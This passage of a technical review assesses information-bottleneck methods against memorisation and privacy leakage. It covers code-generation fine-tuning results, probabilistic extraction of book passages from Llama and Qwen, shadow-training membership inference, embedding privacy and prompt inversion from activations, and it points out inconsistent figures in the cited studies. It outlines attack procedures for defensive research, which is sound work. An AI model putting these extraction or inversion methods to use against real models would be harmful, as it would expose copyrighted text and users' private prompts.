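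### Results on Verilog problems

The test problems come from VerilogEval, which has one set of problems written by people and another with descriptions written by language models. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and unit tests check whether each one works. The table gives the percentage that work for DeepSeek-Coder at a low sampling temperature of 0.2.

| Measure | Human-written: base | Human-written: ordinary | Human-written: penalty | Machine-written: ordinary | Machine-written: penalty |
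|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample correct | 34.62 | 42.63 | 51.99 | 67.83 | 75.67 |
| At least 1 of 10 correct | 44.23 | 57.77 | 55.77 | 76.92 | 79.02 |
| At least 5 of 10 correct | 36.54 | 41.03 | 51.92 | 72.73 | 77.62 |
| All 10 correct | 24.36 | 27.56 | 48.07 | 49.65 | 69.23 |

On the human-written problems, the penalty raised the one-sample success rate by 9 points and the share of problems with ten correct answers by more than 20. The share with at least one correct answer fell by 2 points.

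A loss of diversity would explain this fall. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. A model that always writes the same program gets all ten attempts right or none. If the penalty makes the model's answers more alike, the model will always solve some of the problems it used to solve occasionally, and never solve others.

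The table fits this account. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% of the human-written problems on some attempts but not on others. With the penalty, only 8% of problems had such mixed results. The share of problems solved at least once fell by 2 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 156 problems, so this is a difference of about three problems, which could easily be chance. On the machine-written problems, the same share rose by 2 points. The penalty therefore made the model much more consistent on the problems it could solve, while hardly changing how many it could solve.

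A lower sampling temperature also makes answers more consistent, without extra training. The temperature controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next token. Wang and colleagues tested higher temperatures, where the penalised model did much better. At a temperature of 1.0, it solved 34.22% of human-written problems in all five attempts, against 4.32% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test temperatures below 0.2. They sometimes describe the one-sample score as the result of greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token, but the scores are consistent with an average over ten samples per problem.

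As a rough estimate, suppose a lower temperature made the ordinary model always right on the problems it solved at least half the time and always wrong on the others. Its score for ten correct answers would rise from 27.56% to 41.03%, about two-thirds of the gain from the penalty. Its one-sample score would also be about 41%, no better than before. Greater consistency alone would therefore not explain the rise to 51.99%, unless correct programs were often the most common answer even on problems where most attempts failed.

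### How far the gains support the explanation

Higher scores on test problems do not show that the penalty got past a memorisation barrier. Wang and colleagues report Min-20% scores for the base model and for the model after ordinary fine-tuning, but not for the model trained with the penalty. A direct test would compare that model's scores on its training programs with its scores on similar programs it had not seen. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the penalty reduced memorisation.

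It is also unclear whether the penalty does better than simply pruning the data. Wang and colleagues plot the scores after pruning but don't list them, so we can't compare them precisely with the 9-point gain from the penalty. They argue that pruning is fragile because the best share to remove varied. It was 10% for DeepSeek-Coder and about 20% for another model, CodeLlama, but 30% for DeepSeek-Coder when measured by its chance of success in five attempts. That is a fair point, but they also had to tune the penalty's two weights.

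Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran an experiment with the extra layer but no KL penalty. A similar experiment here would show how much of the gain comes from the added branch, which is especially useful to know because the branch adds a second prediction task to training. Wang and colleagues also don't report the spread between training runs, so the smaller gains are hard to judge.

No other group seems to have published a replication. The other models in the same study also improved, but most of the gains were smaller. For CodeLlama on the human-written Verilog problems, one-sample success rose from 46.15% to 49.68%, and success on all ten attempts from 43.59% to 45.51%. CodeLlama's reported rates of at least one success are lower for ten attempts than for five, which is impossible, so these figures must contain an error.

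Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on about 111,000 examples in several programming languages and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. For Llama-3-8B, one-sample success rose from 56.70% to 61.60%, and success on all ten attempts rose from 30.49% to 37.20%. The share of problems with at least one success barely changed, from 79.27% to 79.88%, which again suggests a gain in consistency. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B-v1.5, one-sample success rose from 51.28% to 54.57%. But several of the DeepSeek scores after ordinary fine-tuning don't match a whole number of problems out of 164. They do match one out of 156, the apparent size of the Verilog set, so part of the baseline may come from the wrong test.

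## Attacks that test what a bottlenecked model reveals

The fine-tuning studies judged their bottlenecks by task scores, which are poor evidence of what a model has stored. Attacking the finished model to see how much an outsider can recover is a more direct test. In the most relevant test, placing a bottleneck behind a frozen language model reduced the number of book passages an attacker could extract by about three-quarters, compared with about half for an ordinary layer in the same place. The bottleneck seems to help, but this attack and the others below also show that a limit on average information is far from a privacy guarantee.

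### The extraction score

The usual extraction test splits a training passage in two, prompts the model with the beginning, and checks whether the model's most likely continuation matches the rest word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a single attempt understates the risk. In one of their examples, the model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens, but the true 37th token was only its second choice, so the passage counted as safe. With random sampling, which sometimes picks the second choice, the model produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average to extract it.

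They therefore score a passage by the probability that the model continues it exactly. For a passage z with a prompt of a tokens and a continuation of j tokens,

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

One run of the model over the passage gives all the factors, so nobody has to sample thousands of continuations. An attacker needs 1/p_z attempts on average to get the passage once.

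The score falls quickly as the continuation gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation scores 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when its score is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model almost never reaches that on training text unless it has memorised the passage. Since the prompt does not contain the continuation, the model must have stored it in its weights. Cooper and colleagues ran this test along the full length of 200 books with 14 open-weight models, and found that most of the models had memorised little of most of the books.

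A low score is weaker evidence against memorisation than a high score is for it, because another prompt or a looser matching standard may still reveal the text. Cooper and colleagues note that passages scoring near 0.1% can often be recovered almost word for word in a single deterministic attempt.

### Extracting books through a bottleneck

El Zein and colleagues used this score to test a bottleneck on the open-weight models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Between each model's body and its output layer, they inserted an NVIB layer, which limits both the number of vectors and the information in each. They trained only the new layer, for five passes over a collection of reasoning problems and instructions. The loss was next-token prediction loss plus the two NVIB penalties, each weighted by 0.001.

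Any new layer in this position could disturb the exact wording of a memorised passage. El Zein and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary transformer layer in the same place, on the same data, without the penalties. It was slightly smaller than the bottleneck. In Llama, the ordinary layer had 218 million parameters and the bottleneck had 251 million.

The table gives the number of passages that scored at least 0.1%. The totals cover 14 books for Llama and seven for Qwen.

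| Book | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary layer | Llama, bottleneck | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary layer | Qwen, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 | 32 | 18 | 11 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 | 94 | 64 | 14 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 | 103 | 67 | 42 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 | 600 | 260 | 122 |
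| All books tested | 8,794 | 4,686 | 2,145 | 975 | 486 | 222 |

For Llama, the ordinary layer removed 47% of the extractable passages and the bottleneck removed 76%. For Qwen, the figures were 50% and 77%. So more than 60% of the bottleneck's effect came from adding a trained layer of any kind.

The bottleneck's advantage over the ordinary layer also varied between books. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the count for Llama fell from 1,264 to 698 with the ordinary layer and to 163 with the bottleneck. For *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, it fell from 262 to 129 with the ordinary layer and to 126 with the bottleneck, so the penalties added almost nothing. *Crime and Punishment* was the most resistant of the heavily memorised books, possibly because the novel dates from 1866 and old translations are free to copy, so Llama's training data may have contained many copies of it.

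The average score over all passages, including those below the threshold, fell even more than the counts. For *Animal Farm* with Llama, the average dropped from 1.05% to 0.29% with the ordinary layer and 0.05% with the bottleneck. An attacker who prompted with a random passage from the book would succeed about once in 95 attempts against the original model and once in 2,000 against the model with the bottleneck.

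The passages in these counts are probably short. El Zein and colleagues list results at several prompt lengths for one book with each of the two models, and both times the main count matches the result for an 80-token prompt followed by a 20-token continuation, which is about 15 words. A continuation that short passes the threshold if its tokens have an average probability of 71%. For *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* with Llama, the counts at this length were 320 for the original model, 187 for the ordinary layer and 163 for the bottleneck. On the stricter test that Cooper and colleagues use, with 50-token continuations, the counts were 15, 2 and 1, so the ordinary layer alone removed almost all of the extractable passages.

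### Why the bottleneck might reduce extraction

El Zein and colleagues suggest that a memorised passage depends on fine detail in the model's final vectors, which the bottleneck filters out. The penalty may not work this way, because the code only has to identify the next token to continue a memorised book, and that takes no more information than identifying a token the model predicted from general knowledge of English. In the meta-learning experiments, networks could likewise work out a stored answer before the bottleneck and pass it through in a few bits.

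A simpler explanation is that the new layer made Llama worse at continuing novels in general. The layer was trained on reasoning problems and instructions, so nothing rewarded it for preserving literary prose, and the penalties may have removed more of the information that those tasks did not require. One could test this by comparing the models' predictions on novels published after their training data ended. If those predictions worsened as much as the predictions on memorised books, the lower extraction scores would be a side effect of the model's reduced skill with prose. El Zein and colleagues do not report such a test, and none of their benchmarks measures how well the model writes or predicts ordinary prose.

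### What the bottleneck cost in accuracy

They compared the models on six standard benchmarks. MMLU, MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro test knowledge across many subjects, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, MuSR tests reasoning over stories, and IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary layer | Llama, bottleneck | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary layer | Qwen, bottleneck |
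|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.0 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | 25.8 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 63.6 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.8 | 33.8 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 28.8 |
| MuSR | 36.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| IFEval | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 90.3 |

With the bottleneck, Llama lost 4.2 points on MMLU and 3.9 on MMLU-Pro. The added layer alone caused 4.0 points of the first loss and all of the second. Only the 2.5-point loss on GPQA Diamond appeared with the bottleneck and not with the ordinary layer. That is five of the benchmark's 198 questions, and guessing among four answers gives 25%. Qwen lost at most 1.2 points on any benchmark.

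Some of these scores probably depend on the format of the answers as much as on knowledge. Llama scored 64.0% on MMLU but 25.8% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same test, while Qwen did much better on the corrected one. Llama gained almost ten points on IFEval with both layers, so the gain came from training on instructions. With the bottleneck, Llama scored 8.5 points lower on MMLU-Redux and 6.5 points lower on GPQA Diamond than with the ordinary layer, its largest losses in the table. The bottleneck also made Llama about 10% slower at generating text.

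### What remains in the frozen weights

El Zein and colleagues point out that their method reduced extraction but left the memorised text in the model's parameters. Anyone who has the weights can delete the added layer and recover the original model. The method could therefore protect a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but not one whose weights are public.

Resistance to extraction attacks may not settle the copyright question. Cooper and colleagues explain that a model which has memorised most of a work may itself count as a copy of it under US law, even if nobody has a practical way to extract the text.

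The layer uses the mean code without noise at inference, so the measured scores are the only evidence of its protection. Those scores come from attacks that prompt the model with the book's own text. El Zein and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, for example by fine-tuning the model on a few chapters.

### Detecting who was in the training set

Membership inference, deciding whether a record was in the training set, requires much less from the model than extraction. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy*, describe the standard attack, called shadow training:

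1. The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data.
2. They train a "shadow" model on part of it, to imitate the target.
3. They record the shadow model's predicted probabilities, both for records it was trained on and for records it was not.
4. They train a classifier to tell these two groups apart.
5. They give the classifier the target model's predictions for the record in question.

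The attack works because models are usually more confident about their training data. Dai and colleagues studied it on graph neural networks, which classify each item using its own features and the items it is linked to. In the Cora dataset, for example, the items are scientific papers and the links are citations. Only 2% of the papers had labels for training, so overfitting was severe.

The researchers expected a bottleneck to help because I(X;Z) is at least as large as I(Z;Y), so limiting I(X;Z) also limits how closely the network can fit its training labels. The code still needs room for the label, so the limit has an effect only when it is tight enough to stop the network from fitting some training labels. When they added the standard KL penalty to an ordinary graph network, the attack became less accurate, and its accuracy fell further when more papers had labels.

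The table shows the attack's score, the chance that it ranks a random training item above a random non-training item. Guessing gives 50%. Pseudo-labels are labels the network predicts for unlabelled items and then trains on.

| Method | Cora, accuracy | Cora, attack score | Pubmed, accuracy | Pubmed, attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 73.2 | 90.6 | 79.9 | 75.1 |
| Earlier graph bottleneck | 72.5 | 86.6 | 78.1 | 68.5 |
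| Pseudo-labels, no bottleneck | 74.7 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| Bottleneck and pseudo-labels | 78.1 | 57.4 | 81.4 | 53.9 |

Most of the reduction in attack score came from the pseudo-labels. On Cora they lowered the score by 29 points without any bottleneck, whereas the earlier graph bottleneck lowered it by 4. Pseudo-labels make the network confident about unlabelled items too, so the attacker can no longer use confidence to find the labelled ones. The full method improved accuracy and privacy, but it also includes a component that discards unhelpful links, so its gain over pseudo-labels alone is not due only to compression.

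Whether an example was in the training set is a yes-or-no fact, so a model can leak it through a small difference in confidence that carries less than one bit. Any code with room for the label also has room for that difference. A bottleneck can make membership inference less successful by reducing overfitting, but the bound on I(X;Z) does not rule the attack out.

### Why an average is a weak guarantee

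The KL penalty bounds the average information that a code carries about an input. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) interpret this kind of information through an attack. The attacker assigns a probability to each possible value of a secret and loses −log of the probability assigned to the true value. Before seeing the code, the attacker's best average loss is the secret's entropy. Seeing the code reduces this loss by exactly the mutual information between the secret and the code.

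The average information that codes carry about their texts can be tiny even when a few texts are badly exposed. Suppose one text in every 10,000 is unusual and its code carries 100 bits about it, while the codes of all the other texts carry nothing. The average is 100/10,000 = 0.01 bits per text, which looks like almost perfect privacy. But 100 bits are enough to single out one text among 10³⁰, so the people who wrote the unusual texts have no privacy.

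Differential privacy is a guarantee for every input. In the version that applies to shared data, a random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta$$

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no output can be more than 1.11 times as likely for one text as for another. The code in the example exceeds this limit because some output must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely for an unusual text as for some other text, which requires an ε of at least 69.

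Differential privacy also needs no knowledge of how the data are distributed, whereas a measure based on mutual information does, as Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022) note in *Bottlenecks CLUB*. If the real inputs differ from those used to estimate mutual information, the estimate may be wrong. But mutual information can measure what leaks about one particular secret. A bottleneck does not use this advantage, because its objective does not specify a secret. It discards what does not help to predict the label, so if a person's illness does help, training favours keeping it. In the opposite problem, which Makhdoumi and colleagues call the privacy funnel, the aim is to keep as much information about the data as required while revealing as little as possible about a chosen secret.

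### Private text embeddings

El Zein and Henderson want people to be able to share a text's embedding, the list of vectors that represents it, without revealing the text. Their NVIB layer keeps its noise at test time and has no skip connection, so all the information must pass through the layer. The attacker wants to recover an input, not the training data, and the KL penalty's bound covers this case.

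They measure privacy with the Rényi divergence, which compares the distribution Q of codes for one text with the distribution Q′ for another:

$$D_\lambda(Q\,\|\,Q') = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\int Q(z)\left(\frac{Q(z)}{Q'(z)}\right)^{\lambda-1}dz$$

As λ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over codes. As λ grows, the Rényi divergence approaches the largest log-ratio of any code. The choice of λ matters a great deal. For example, suppose that one code in 10,000 drawn for a text is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely for that text as for another, and all other codes are about equally likely for both. The KL divergence is then 0.01 bits, while the Rényi divergence is 1.4 bits at λ = 1.1 and 87 bits at λ = 2.

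El Zein and Henderson use λ = 1.1, close to the average. Their "worst case" is the largest divergence between any two texts in the test set. The table gives their results on MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, for several weights on the NVIB penalties. The last column gives the divergences converted into a variant of ε that compares a text with typical other texts, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

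| Penalty weight | Accuracy (%) | Divergence, worst pair | Divergence, average pair | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82.5 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 10.95 |
| 0.01 | 83.0 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 10.70 |
| 0.1 | 68.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10.50 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 10.40 |

At a weight of 0.01, the embeddings were slightly more accurate than plain BERT, which scored 81.2%. A divergence of 0.34 nats means an attacker who sees one embedding and must decide which of two texts it came from is right at most 71% of the time. Adding fixed Gaussian noise to a single vector for the whole text gave 82.4% accuracy and a worst-case divergence of 2.98, so the learned noise protected the texts much better at about the same accuracy.

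The ε values are much less reassuring, because an ε of 10.7 allows an output to be about 44,000 times as likely for one text as for a typical other text. ε also hardly changes when the layer collapses. At a weight of 1, the accuracy and F1 score match those of a model that always answers "paraphrase", so the embeddings carry almost no information, yet ε is still 10.4. Most of the reported ε therefore seems to come from the method of converting divergences to ε, and ε is of little use for comparing settings.

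The largest divergence in a test set also does not limit the divergence for other texts, because the encoder could place the mean for a new text very far from the others. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *Nonparametric Variational Differential Privacy via Embedding Parameter Clipping*, address this by restricting the encoder's outputs. They cap the length of each mean vector, set a minimum for the noise, and keep the pseudo-counts, which set each vector's weight, within a fixed range.

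On MRPC, this reduced the worst-case divergence from 0.34 to 0.013 and lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 81.6%. On a sentence-similarity task, the divergence fell from 1.41 to 0.42 and the score rose slightly, from 85.2 to 85.7. On sentiment classification, the divergence rose from 0.19 to 0.22 and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.1%.

The minimum noise level is too low for a strict guarantee, because the formula for the divergence divides by zero when one text has the minimum noise and another has as much noise as the prior. A slightly higher minimum would give a finite limit on the divergence for every pair of texts.

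Neither study ran an attack. If the divergence were small for every pair of texts, an attack would be unnecessary because the bound would limit what any attacker could do, but these figures cover only the texts tested. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* why testing matters without such a guarantee. Adding simple Gaussian noise to text embeddings works well against standard attacks, but an attacker who accounted for the noise could still reconstruct sensitive text without ever seeing a clean embedding.

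### Recovering prompts from activations

A phone that can't run a whole language model can run the first few layers and send the resulting vectors, called activations, to a server that runs the rest. The server can then try to reconstruct the user's prompt from the activations. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, found that sending activations from a later layer gives little extra protection. With no defence, an attacker recovered 85% of the tokens in medical texts from layer 4 of LLaMA-2-7B and 81% from layer 16.

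Their defence uses a bottleneck without noise or a KL penalty. After each of the first four layers, a small module compresses every vector from thousands of numbers to a few hundred and expands it again, with no skip connection around it. During training, a second network is trained to recover the prompt from the activations, while the modules are trained to prevent this and keep the language model's predictions accurate.

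The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B with 256 numbers per vector, against an attacker trained from scratch on the protected activations. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Perplexity | Tokens recovered, medium defence | Perplexity | Tokens recovered, strong defence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
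| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 33.7 | 63.4% | 90.1 | 38.9% | 95.9 |
| Medical notes | 88.7% | 25.9 | 53.7% | 60.1 | 34.8% | 82.6 |
| Legal cases | 96.7% | 7.8 | 53.8% | 11.9 | 34.5% | 30.9 |

Even with the medium defence, the attacker recovered more than half of the tokens, and perplexity on the medical notes more than doubled. For another model, Mistral-7B, recovery on the medical notes fell from 87.1% to 60.8%, while perplexity rose only from 29.4 to 30.1. Gaussian noise was a worse defence for LLaMA-2-7B. A small amount left 89.4% of the legal tokens recoverable, and a larger amount raised perplexity on the legal cases from 10 to 903.

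Noorbakhsh and colleagues' comparison with other defences gives lower recovery rates for their method, about 51% on all three kinds of text. Those figures match the results for the network that trained alongside the defence, which is a weaker attacker. When they kept the skip connections, that network recovered only about 50% of the tokens but a new attacker recovered more than 85%, so the information was still there in a form that the first network had not learned to decode.

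They also report that the defence hides sensitive words better than common ones. In one reconstructed review, the attacker recovered most of the ordinary words and the airline's name but got the route wrong. Under the strong defence, they report that the attacker recovered 54–58% of sensitive tokens and 88–99% of common ones. The overall recovery rate has to lie between these two ranges, but the overall rates they list for the same model are all below 50%, so the two sets of figures must come from different set-ups.

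They support the method with a bound based on Fano's inequality. If the activations A carry I(x;A) bits about a prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary of V, the chance of recovering the whole prompt exactly is at most

$$\frac{I(x;A)+1}{n\log_2 V}$$

For 64 tokens and LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000, the denominator is 958 bits, so activations that carry 100 bits would allow exact recovery at most 11% of the time. But this form of the inequality assumes that all token sequences are equally likely, and real prompts are far more predictable. If a 64-token prompt has only 200 bits of entropy, Fano's inequality gives a limit of 90%.

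The narrow layer does little to guarantee that information is lost, because a vector of 256 16-bit numbers can hold 4,096 bits and identifying one token takes only 15. Any loss therefore comes from training the modules against an attacker, and only tests with new attackers can measure it.
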